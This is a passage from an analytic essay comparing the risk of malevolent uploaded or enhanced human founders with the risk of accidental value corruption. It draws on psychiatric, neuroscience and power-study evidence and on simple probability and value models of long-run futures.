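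The results for psychopathy are similar but less exact. *A systematic review of the heritability of specific psychopathic traits* (Dhanani, Kumari and colleagues, 2017) found modest to high heritability across 24 studies, highest for callousness and lack of emotion. A study of 1,912 Swedish adolescent twins, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found heritability of 33% to 53%, depending on the trait. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy* (Slawinski, Carsten and colleagues, 2018) combined 16 samples and found that family environment did matter for callous and manipulative traits in childhood and adolescence, but not in adulthood.

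Suppose one parent is three standard deviations above average in narcissism and the other is average. With a heritability of 50%, their children would average 0.75 standard deviations above the population mean. Only about 0.8% of such children would be as narcissistic as the extreme parent, though that is six times the 0.13% rate among children generally. Most very narcissistic people have parents who are far less extreme, so a germline programme that used only pleasant parents would still produce some unpleasant children.

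Upbringing may have more influence on moral reasoning. Campbell, Schermer and colleagues (2009) tested 154 pairs of identical twins and 82 pairs of fraternal twins in *A Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality and Moral Development*. On the most principled kind of moral reasoning, identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins (correlations of 0.38 and 0.39), which suggests that genes made no difference. The sample was too small to settle the question, and people who reason well about dilemmas in a questionnaire don't necessarily behave well.

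Heritability matters much less for uploads. Anyone who volunteers to be scanned is an adult whose character has mostly formed, and a faithful copy will have the same character, whether genes or experience shaped it.

### Drugs that change what people want

The clearest evidence that a treatment can accidentally alter motives comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease. Patients lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, help patients move, but some who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

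The DOMINION study is the main source on how many patients have such disorders, according to the review *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains that they chose patients at random from those attending scheduled appointments at clinics in the United States and Canada, and that a drug manufacturer supported the work. MDedge reported the results from a conference:

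| Current disorder | Patients on dopamine agonists | Patients not on them |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, about one patient in ten had a disorder at the time of the interview because of them. A single interview cannot establish that, because doctors might prescribe the drugs to different sorts of patients, and it misses disorders that have come and gone. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed patients for five years. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* gives their number as 411. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's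 patients taking dopamine agonists* reported that by the end, 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist had experienced a disorder, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken one. Higher doses and longer treatment raised the risk, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. This pattern is hard to explain unless the drug is the cause.

Parkinson's disease itself damages the brain, so the disease, rather than the drugs, might cause patients' impulse control disorders. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7% of 613 patients had such a disorder, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. But doctors also give dopamine agonists to people with pituitary tumours, who do not have Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026)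 found that the drugs multiplied these patients' odds of a disorder by about 2.4, close to the 2.7 in DOMINION, though their increase in gambling was not statistically significant. So the drugs probably have this effect even in brains without Parkinson's.

A careful accountant who starts to gamble away the family savings has certainly changed for the worse by their earlier standards, and probably by the standard of ideal reflection too. Yet many such patients still hold their old values and fail to live up to them, so it is unclear whether their values have been corrupted. Most of the harm falls on themselves and their families, and they do not usually become eager to dominate anybody. The studies therefore show that a treatment aimed at one function can change motives in a large minority of recipients, but not that it would make many people callous.

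These disorders are also easy to miss. Doctors prescribed the newer agonists for several years before recognising the problem, and few patients mention it unless asked, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026). An enhanced person who enjoyed a new appetite might be even less likely to report it.

### Electrodes in the brain

Deep brain stimulation is the closest existing treatment to an enhancing implant. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, usually to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Researchers disagree about whether it also changes personality, and how often.

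*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients scored lower on persistence and on self-transcendence (roughly, a sense of connection with something larger than themselves), and their relatives thought they had become more likely to act without thinking. But the patients' and relatives' questionnaires had about 17 scales in total, so we should expect nearly one significant result by chance. The patients had also reduced their dopamine drugs, which could have changed their behaviour in either direction.

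Asking people to look back gives much higher figures. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 12 of 17 stimulation patients said they had become less extraverted, and relatives of 14 of the 17 said the patient had become more neurotic. But 15 patients with a drug pump and no electrodes reported broadly similar changes. This suggests that much of the reported change came from the illness, ageing or faulty memory.

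Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the evidence and noted the lack of randomised trials. The corrected table in their *Corrigendum* (2023) shows inconsistent results. For novelty-seeking, one study found signs of a decrease, another found signs of an increase, and two found no change. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, and found that ethicists had asserted such changes far more often than anyone had tested for them. Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about what personality is, as *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) observes, so a patient who becomes livelier because they can walk again has changed by some definitions but not others.

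Interviews give a better idea of what the changes are like. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients or carers described impulsive, irritable or more selfish behaviour, which sometimes faded after a few months and sometimes lasted. In *Becoming more oneself?*, people who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder described important changes, but these were mostly continuous with who they had been. Some said they had always held the same opinions but now dared to say them aloud.

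The evidence on implants is mildly reassuring, since years of putting electrodes into human brains have not turned many patients into tyrants. But surgeons use a few electrodes to correct a fault, whereas an implant that greatly improved thinking would probably need far more connections and would have to alter how a healthy person makes decisions.

### Injury to the frontal lobes

Brain injuries are a better guide to what a bad scan might do, because an injury removes something that used to work. Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996), in *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, compared 279 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans. Men with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes scored higher for aggression than uninjured men or those with wounds elsewhere. Their aggression was mostly verbal rather than physical. The size of the wound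 made no difference, which suggests that a small fault in the wrong place could change a person's character more than a large one elsewhere.

The veterans had learned how to behave before they were hurt, but Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but behaved badly all their lives, showed little guilt and reasoned about moral questions like young children. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they support the worry that engineers might copy somebody's intelligence and lose their concern for other people. An upload with this defect could still pass tests of ability.

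Damage in many parts of the brain may also have this effect. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 17 cases in which people began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, but all were connected to one network, which includes areas involved in moral judgement. Because Darby and colleagues started with people who had offended, they could not say how many people with similar lesions never do. Brower and Price reviewed the research on frontal damage and violence in 2001 and concluded that such damage does raise the risk of aggressive outbursts, but by less than people commonly suppose.

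Wounds and tumours destroy tissue, but a scanning error might make every connection slightly too strong or too weak. Nobody knows whether that would be milder, because no injury alters a whole brain in this way at once.

### Whether power changes people

The most famous experiment on whether a position of power can corrupt ordinary people is also one of the least reliable. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and he stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel. But Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC without such coaching, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

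Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) tested whether the advertisement had attracted unusual people. They placed one advertisement for a psychological study of prison life and another that didn't mention prison. The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and lower on empathy. What looked like corruption by power may therefore have been partly malevolence that the participants already had. An advertisement for people who want to become the first superhuman minds could attract similar people.

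Althaus and Baumann cite two later papers to support the idea that power corrupts. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had people play games for real money in which a leader decided how to pay themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves in ways that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues (2018) found that power over other people was associated with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life was associated with less of both.

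Other laboratory research on power has replicated poorly. In a 2010 experiment with 42 people, standing in an expansive pose for two minutes appeared to make participants feel powerful, change their hormone levels and increase their risk-taking. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people and confirmed only that the pose made people feel powerful.

The experiments are moderate evidence that people behave more selfishly when they have unchecked power, but weak evidence that power changes what they fundamentally want. A leader who takes extra money when it becomes possible may have wanted it all along, and the games were far too short to tell. To judge how decades in power would affect a founder, we have to rely on history, where nobody assigned power at random.

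### Genes that affect both intelligence and character

Genetic correlations come from large samples of mostly healthy people, so they avoid the problem of studying patients. They also concern ability, which enhancement would target. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) analysed data on 269,867 people and found that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence were also associated with a lower risk of schizophrenia (a correlation of about −0.2) and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (about −0.4), but a higher chance of autism (about 0.25).

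If we multiply these correlations by a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in IQ, the rate of schizophrenia would fall from about 1% to 0.14%, and that of autism would rise from about 2% to 11%. Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people tend to score lower on some kinds of empathy but are no more malevolent than average, so more autism would not mean more malevolence. The calculation assumes that correlations from the normal range hold far outside it, which may well be false.

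The correlation between intelligence and kindness or callousness matters more here, but the evidence on it is more limited. Jorge Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) used data on about 85,000 people and found that genetic variants linked to antisocial behaviour also tend to be linked to less education. This is encouraging, but some of the link may reflect poverty, since families pass on their circumstances as well as their genes. In studies that measure personality rather than genes, intelligence has almost no correlation with agreeableness, and a 2013 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found almost none with the Dark Triad (the Dark Tetrad without sadism). So selecting for intelligence would probably not make people crueller on average, and might make them slightly less antisocial.

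The side effects could depend on which genetic score a company uses. Many genetic predictors are based on years of education, which is easier to record than IQ. Perline Demange and colleagues (2021) separated the part of educational success that test scores explain from the part they do not, such as persistence, and found that the second part was associated with a *higher* risk of schizophrenia. Parents who thought they were selecting for intelligence could therefore get a different mix of side effects from those in Savage's figures. Selecting for other admired qualities could also have side effects. In *Survival of the Scheming*, a twin study, shared genes explained the whole correlation between psychopathy and mental toughness, so selecting for toughness would tend to change psychopathy as well.

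### A hundred founders

Suppose there are 100 founders and each has a 1% chance of being malevolent, independently of the others. The chance that none is malevolent is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. At the looser rate of 4.5%, the chance of at least one rises to 99%. But the expected number is only 1 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so most of the founders are almost certainly not malevolent.

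Now suppose all 100 founders are decent people, and there is a 1% chance that the emulation method has a fault that damages everyone's concern for others. The expected number of bad founders is again one, but this average comes from a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100.

The difference is in the correlation between founders. If n is the number of founders, p the chance that any one of them is bad, and ρ the correlation between any two, then

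variance of the number of bad founders = n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

If each of 100 founders has a 1% chance of being bad, the standard deviation of the number of bad founders is about 1 when the founders' outcomes are uncorrelated and about 10 when they are perfectly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises it to 2.4. Which danger is more likely therefore depends on how many bad founders are needed to cause the damage.

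| Bad founders needed | Malevolence, 1% each | Malevolence, 4.5% each | Shared fault, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 94% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 47% | 1% |
| 10 | Under 0.0001% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 51 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1% |

If the chance of a shared fault is 1%, a figure used only for illustration, and the malevolence rate is also 1%, malevolent founders are the more likely problem when four or fewer are enough. Otherwise, a shared fault is more likely. At a malevolence rate of 4.5%, that threshold rises to ten. If one malevolent founder is enough, a shared fault is the more likely problem only if its probability is above 63%, even at the lower malevolence rate. If it takes a majority, almost any chance of a fault is greater than the chance of 51 founders being independently malevolent.

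Real cases would be less clear-cut in both columns. Malevolence may not be independent from one founder to the next, since whoever runs the project decides whom to scan. If there were a 2% chance that a would-be tyrant controlled the selection and gave 60 of the places to people like himself, a malevolent majority would be twice as likely as the shared fault. Malevolence would also be correlated among founders who had all passed the same interview, if it was easy to pass by lying.

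A shared cause also doesn't have to affect everyone. In Corvol's study, about half of the patients who took an agonist never developed a disorder. The Spanish study found that patients with these disorders were more likely than other patients to have a history of them or to have been impulsive before the illness. If an enhancement drug affected 51.5% of its users and 100 founders took it, the chance that a majority of them were affected would be somewhat better than even. Uploads might respond more uniformly than patients, because they would all run on the same simulated neurons.

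### When one bad founder is enough

One untrustworthy person is enough to cause serious harm when that person can act alone, in secret and before anyone can respond. Examples would be releasing an engineered disease, or seizing most of the available computers to make copies of oneself, if the first to do so could then keep everyone else out. One may also be enough where each founder has sole charge of something vital. If one founder in 100 is untrustworthy and controls the power supply, the other 99 cannot make up for it.

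Founders might decide by majority vote on a constitution, on how to train their successors or on whether to allow self-modification. A single sadist among 100 would lose such a vote, and founders with sound values could also watch the others and remove anyone who became dangerous. A fault that affected most founders would remove both protections. This could happen without a conspiracy, because founders who had all lost the same concern might sincerely agree that nothing was wrong.

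Some decisions need the consent of two or three people, as when two officers have to turn separate keys to launch a missile. If 1% of people were malevolent, two officers chosen independently would both be malevolent only once in 10,000 times, but a shared fault would affect both whenever it occurred. Requiring several people to agree therefore gives very good protection against independent malevolence but almost none against a fault they all have.

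The number needed also depends on how readily decent people go along with a bad one. Althaus and Baumann cite Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts because an experimenter told them to. In Jerry Burger's partial replication (2009), 70% were willing to go past 150 volts, the point at which he stopped them for ethical reasons. In a comparable version of Milgram's experiment, 82.5% continued past that point. The participants were not malevolent, and most were plainly uncomfortable. A malevolent founder whom the others accepted as their leader might therefore get a majority to go along without changing anyone's values.

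## How much harm each would do, and for how long

The less likely danger could still be the greater one if it did much more harm or lasted much longer. Some people who study the long-run future think a small error in the values guiding it could be nearly as bad as extinction. If they are right, accidental corruption could be that harmful, even though a founder whose concern for others has weakened seems less frightening than a sadist.

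### Whether slightly wrong values would lose nearly everything

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless minds with detailed human values shape it. He was thinking of artificial minds, but the minds in his examples have nearly all human values and lack just one. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to might always feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends, without doing either. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

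Something like the last case could happen to uploads even if their motives stayed the same. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of Hanson's book on emulations, warns that uploads might not be conscious, since the science of consciousness is far from settled. Unlike a lack of consciousness alone, a fault that made uploads stop caring whether anyone was conscious would be value corruption, and they would then have no reason to check.

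The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree about familiar choices and still disagree about the best possible world. Nearly all moral theories favour giving to charity and oppose robbing the poor, because people designed the theories to fit such judgements. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about a great deal in daily life with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. A founder with enough power to rearrange everything could choose among options far outside ordinary experience, where a small difference in values might lead to a very different choice.

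How much harm this would do depends on how a founder's damaged and original values compare for extreme options. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary options. If the correlation held everywhere, an option ten standard deviations above average by the damaged values would be about nine above average by the original ones, and little would be lost. The argument for fragility depends on the correlation breaking down as the range of options widens, and Carlsmith says its proponents still have to explain when and why that would happen. Yudkowsky's examples each remove a whole value, which makes a breakdown easy to imagine, but weakening a value by a tenth might do much less damage.

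Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to ordinary people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with life inside an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Even one person's values change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. If every small difference in values made the future nearly worthless, nobody could trust their later self, and a perfectly scanned founder would be almost as dangerous as a badly scanned one. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would produce quite good futures. People's values might converge with enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended.

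A small difference in values also does less damage if the founder does not impose it on others. A founder who had lost the capacity for boredom but left others free to live as they liked would mostly spoil their own future. An accident would therefore do the most harm only if the founder used great power to pursue the damaged values as far as possible.

### How much a corrupted future could still be worth

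Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, reach a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's. They think humanity could avoid every obvious catastrophe, become extremely rich, give people most of what they want for themselves, and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. If they are right, many futures that seem wonderful would be worth less than 0.6 on a scale where the best future is worth 1 and an empty one 0. We should then prefer a 60% chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of them.

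In one model, the value of the future is the product of many separate factors. Suppose there are ten, such as how free people are and how well they treat minds unlike their own, and an accident leaves each at 80% of its best level. The future is then worth 0.8 of its maximum if its value is the average of the factors, but only 0.8^10, or about 0.11, if its value is their product. If a fault reduced one factor to zero and left the other nine at their best level, the average would be 0.9 and the product zero. People who agree exactly about what an accident would do to a founder could therefore still disagree about whether most of the future's value would survive.

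A future can score low on this scale without anyone in it being miserable. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, such futures need not be barren, since our own world with all the pain removed might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

The best futures could also be likely even if they make up a small share of the possible ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers worked to build them. Founders whose values had drifted but who still wanted to discover what was best might find it in the same way. A fault that removed that wish would do much more harm, because nobody would be trying to find out what was best.

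### Futures worse than an empty one

Malevolent rulers could do worse than cause extinction if they wanted suffering for its own sake, because extinction would end suffering along with everything good. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus gives this as one of two reasons for worrying most about malevolence and fanaticism. The other is that people with such values may refuse to let anything change them.

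Not every malevolent ruler would want people to suffer. Past tyrants exploited people largely because they needed workers and soldiers. An uploaded tyrant whose copies did all the work would not need subjects, and one who cared only about wealth and status might neglect everyone else or kill them. That would be terrible, but the resulting future might be worth about as much as an empty one. A sadist would want to keep victims alive and conscious. The worst outcomes therefore depend mainly on sadism and vindictiveness, which are less common than selfishness or a desire for control.

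Great suffering may also be easier to produce than a great future. If Yudkowsky is right, a good future needs many different things at once, while extreme pain might need only a few. Incompetence could therefore leave someone who tried to create a paradise with something dull, but it might not stop someone who set out to cause extreme suffering.

Accidents could also cause suffering as a by-product. A commenter on Althaus's essay gave the example of factory farming, which made meat cheaper but caused animals great suffering, although hardly anyone wanted them to suffer. A founder who had lost all empathy might treat copies of other people this way if it were profitable. Althaus agreed that such by-products are a serious worry, but he still considered deliberate harm worse, because the more control people have over the world, the more its condition depends on what they want.

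Althaus adds that it is easier to make a deal with a selfish person than with a malicious one. Someone who causes suffering to save money may accept payment to use a kinder method, while someone who wants the suffering has much less reason to agree. A founder who lost their empathy through a scanning fault would be more like the selfish person, so others could pay them to stop. But if the same fault had affected every founder, nobody with power would care enough to make the offer.

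### Fanatics

Fanatics fall between accidental value corruption and deliberate malice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) defines them by their complete certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Malevolent people are mostly self-interested, while many fanatics would die for their cause. Still, fanaticism and malevolence often occur together. The leaders of fanatical movements have nearly always had strong malevolent traits, although many of their followers have been ordinary people.

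An accident could also produce a fanatic. Suppose an upload who campaigns against poverty finds doubt exhausting and edits some of it away. If the edit goes too far, the upload might come to see every opponent as evil. The corruption would be accidental, but its victims might suffer as much as they would under a malevolent ruler.

Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They attribute about 174 million deaths to fanatics, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. We can't use these figures to compare deliberate harm with accidental harm, because they leave out accidental famines and pandemics. Althaus and his co-authors defend the omission by arguing that technology will eventually prevent most deaths from hunger and disease, so the future will depend increasingly on what powerful people want. This is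 plausible, but it doesn't make malice a greater danger than accidental corruption, because a founder with damaged values also wants the wrong things, and better technology would help that founder get them.

The more important part of their argument is about reflection. Many hopes for the future rely on what people would want after ideal reflection, but somebody who believes a holy book is perfect may see no room for improvement and may wish above all to be more devout. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a theocratic leader who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. They suspect that, deep down, he would rather have the world changed to fit his beliefs.

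This is nearly the opposite of the optimistic view in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. The disagreement is partly about what fanatics' beliefs rest on. If the leader kills heretics only because he thinks God commands it, good evidence that God does not should change his mind, but more information will not help if he values loyalty to the doctrine whatever the evidence. Real fanatics are probably a mixture of both, and Althaus and his co-authors accept that many can reform. An upload who had edited away all doubt might be harder to persuade than any of them.

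Fanatics could also waste much of the future without torturing anybody. Some religious fundamentalists object to music and most books. Althaus and his co-authors call such preferences "fussy", because very few possible worlds would satisfy them. Fanatics might regard a world of extremely happy uploads as an abomination and prevent it. Compromise would also be difficult, since no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, whereas people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could share a society that had plenty of both.

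The researchers also surveyed adults in six countries about eternal punishment. They counted people who agreed that we should create a hell if none existed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. All three were true of 11–14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who scored higher for sadism or fanaticism were somewhat more likely to want a hell (correlations of about 0.25 to 0.37).

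These results are weaker than they look because the analysis kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed, many participants contradicted themselves, and nobody had to act on their answers. But if even one in ten of those people meant what they said, the proportion would be between 1% and 2.5%, similar to estimates for severe psychopathy. Some of them may not be cruel in daily life, so an interviewer looking only for malevolent traits could miss them.

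### When accidents are the greater expected loss

If malice would do three times as much damage as an accident, accidents are the greater danger only if they are more than three times as likely. In symbols, with the best future worth 1, accidents are the greater expected loss when

P(accident) / P(malice) > (1 − value after malice) / (1 − value after an accident)

Each probability is the chance that the given cause determines the long-run future. These probabilities are much lower than the rates of psychopathy or drug side effects in people today, because most people with either problem would never have that much power. All the values in the table are invented.

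| Value after an accident | Value after malice | Accidents are the greater loss if they are more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 times as likely |
| 0.1 | −1 | 2.2 times as likely |
| 0.8 | −1 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.1 | −100 | 112 times as likely |
| 0.8 | −100 | 505 times as likely |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.3 times as likely |

The first five rows of the table could all describe the same two events. An accident might leave a future worth 0.1 or 0.8, depending on whether we value a future by multiplying its parts together or averaging them. Suppose a malevolent world contains no flourishing and one unit of suffering. It would score 0 if we gave that suffering no weight, −1 if we weighed it equally with the flourishing in the best future, and −100 if we gave it a hundred times that weight. With these numbers, the disagreement about suffering changes the answer about fifty-fold, while the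 disagreement about how to combine the parts changes it only about five-fold.

People who care mainly about lost potential tend to see little difference between the two outcomes. *The case for trying to make good futures better* gives a simple model with a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. All other surviving futures are worth 1% of the best. If the best future is worth 1, the expected value is about 0.098. Removing the risk of extinction would raise it only to 0.109, while making every surviving future near-best would raise it to 0.9. Most of the loss comes from futures where nothing obviously terrible happens. On this view, a mildly corrupted founder could do nearly as much harm as a tyrant, so the more likely danger is usually the greater one.

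*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a model whose factors all lie between zero and one leaves out futures of negative value. For somebody who cares only about suffering, those are the only futures that matter. To them, an accident that left a dull but painless world would be no loss, so no number of such accidents could outweigh one sadistic ruler. If accidents did cause suffering, but typically 1% as much as malice, they would be the greater danger only if they were more than 100 times as likely.

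A malevolent or fanatical ruler could do great harm without controlling everything. Althaus and his co-authors think that fanatics might permanently hold a small share of the universe, and that even 1% could contain an enormous amount of suffering. Suppose the best possible universe is worth 1, an empty one 0, and one run entirely by fanatics −100. If fanatics held 1% and the other 99% were as good as possible, the total would be 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe. If a universe run entirely by fanatics were worth −1 instead, the total would be 0.98.

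The figure of −100 should not apply to every malevolent founder. If one in 50 would create a world worth −100 and the other 49 would leave a world worth 0, the average is −2. Accidents that leave a world worth 0.1 would then have to be only 3.3 times as likely as malice, not 112 times, to do as much expected harm. A good estimate of how many malevolent people would want to cause extreme suffering, given unlimited power, would therefore be very useful, but nobody has one.

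The size of each loss also depends on how good the future would have been otherwise. The table measures losses from the best possible future, which we might never have reached. If the future without either problem would have been worth 0.3, an accident that leaves 0.1 reduces its value by only 0.2, and malice that leaves −1 reduces it by 1.3. Accidents would then have to be 6.5 times as likely as malice to match its expected harm, not 2.2 times. If ordinary humanity would have reached only 0.1 anyway, the accident does no harm. People who think that almost every future falls far short of the best therefore have a reason to worry *less* about accidents, because an accident may have little value to destroy.

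### How long a bad ruler could last

These comparisons have so far treated every outcome as permanent. If one kind of harm ends sooner, we have to multiply the loss in each year by the number of years. Suppose a malevolent regime worth −1 a year lasts 1,000 years, and an accident that leaves the world at 0.1 a year goes unnoticed for 100,000. Against a baseline of 1 a year, the total losses are 2,000 and 90,000, so malice would have to be more than 45 times as likely as the accident to be the greater danger. Even a 1,000-year regime worth −100 a year would do only slightly more total damage than the accident.

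Immortality alone would not keep a dictator in power for very long, because the dictator could still lose power in other ways. Suppose a dictator has a 3% chance each year of dying naturally and a 2% chance of losing power in another way. The average reign would be about 20 years. Uploading the dictator would remove the first risk, but the average would still be only about 50 years. To raise it to 100,000 years, the dictator would also have to reduce the second risk to one in 100,000 a year.

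A malicious ruler might be able to stay in power for a very long time. Althaus and his co-authors point out that popular protest has never brought down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the regimes in North Korea and Iran have survived for decades. In future, other countries might not intervene, because defence could become much easier than attack, and they might think that intervention was too expensive or none of their business.

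Copying would help a ruler most by reducing disloyalty among officials. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how a government could find one loyal upload, test it thoroughly and save its state. The government could then run billions of copies as soldiers, police and civil servants, and replace each one with a fresh copy after a short time, before experience changed its loyalties. It could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman says a government could use this system to enforce a liberal constitution or to make an appalling dictatorship permanent.

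If a saved upload had an accidental fault that weakened its concern for others, every fresh copy would have that fault too. A malevolent ruler has a stronger motive to set up a system that keeps making copies from the same saved upload, since almost every tyrant wants to stay in power, while a founder whose values drifted by accident may not want to prevent further change. But founders who all had the same fault might keep their values fixed without much effort, because none of them would see anything to correct.

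A ruler who went back to the same saved state every week would keep the same values but could not learn much. A ruler who kept learning might change over the centuries, perhaps for the better. Officials who never learned would put the state at a serious disadvantage against a rival state, though not against subjects who could not fight back.

### Competition among copies

Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman give a reason to doubt that any founder's values would last. If uploads can copy themselves freely, the ones that leave the most copies will eventually dominate, whatever the founders wanted. In Hanson's economic models, which Shulman relies on, people keep making copies until an upload's wages barely cover the cost of its hardware. At that point, a slightly more productive group could outbid the others for hardware and replace them.

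Suppose that 1% of uploads have some trait, and that uploads with it leave 5% more copies in each round of copying. After n rounds, the share with the trait is

0.01 × 1.05^n / (0.01 × 1.05^n + 0.99)

| Rounds of copying | Share with a 5% advantage | Share with a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 57% | 2.7% |
| 150 | 94% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 6.9% |

Biological people need two or three thousand years for 100 generations. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) suggests that an upload population might double within days, so 100 generations of uploads could take less than a year. The result is the same whether the trait came from a scanning fault, a deliberate edit or somebody's lifelong character. If screening the founders cut the trait's starting share from 1% to 0.1%, the trait would reach any given level only about 47 generations later.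 To stop the trait, screening would have to remove it completely, and nothing could be allowed to bring it back.

Competition can make a population worse without changing anybody's values, because uploads with good values may leave fewer copies. This is neither malice nor accidental corruption in the usual sense. Competition can also cause accidental corruption. Shulman expects strong pressure to adopt edits that raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values, since any group that refused them could fall below subsistence.

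The most successful uploads might not be malevolent. Shulman thinks competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members willingly accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could save one member at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also test changes on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Some people might accept being copied and deleted in this way, since more than a third of the philosophers in one survey thought that a person could survive by having an exact copy replace their original body. Treacherous people would probably make bad members of such a group, so selection could remove some kinds of malevolence.

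But a group whose members cooperate closely could be very dangerous to everyone else. Shulman imagines two countries with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster. A superorganism could soon replace its lost members on captured hardware, so the war might harm it little more than its daily deletions do.

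Neither of Bostrom's two scenarios involves cruelty. In one, uploads save money by hiring specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for making decisions, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, the uploads remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because those who spend time on friendship, jokes or music leave fewer copies. Some people hope that art and play would survive as ways to show off one's abilities, as a peacock does with its tail. Bostrom is doubtful, since uploads would not need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. He claims only that we have no good reason to assume evolution will lead somewhere desirable, not that either scenario is likely.

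### What would stop the selection

Bostrom thinks a ban on undesirable types of upload would probably fail. Error-checking could prevent copying mistakes, but learning and enhancement would still produce new kinds of character, and some people alive today would willingly give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as possible. He prefers to change which types do best. In the example above, a tax that reduced the trait's copying by about 4.8% would cancel its 5% advantage and hold its share at 1%. A 10% reduction would lower the share to about 0.004% after 100 rounds.

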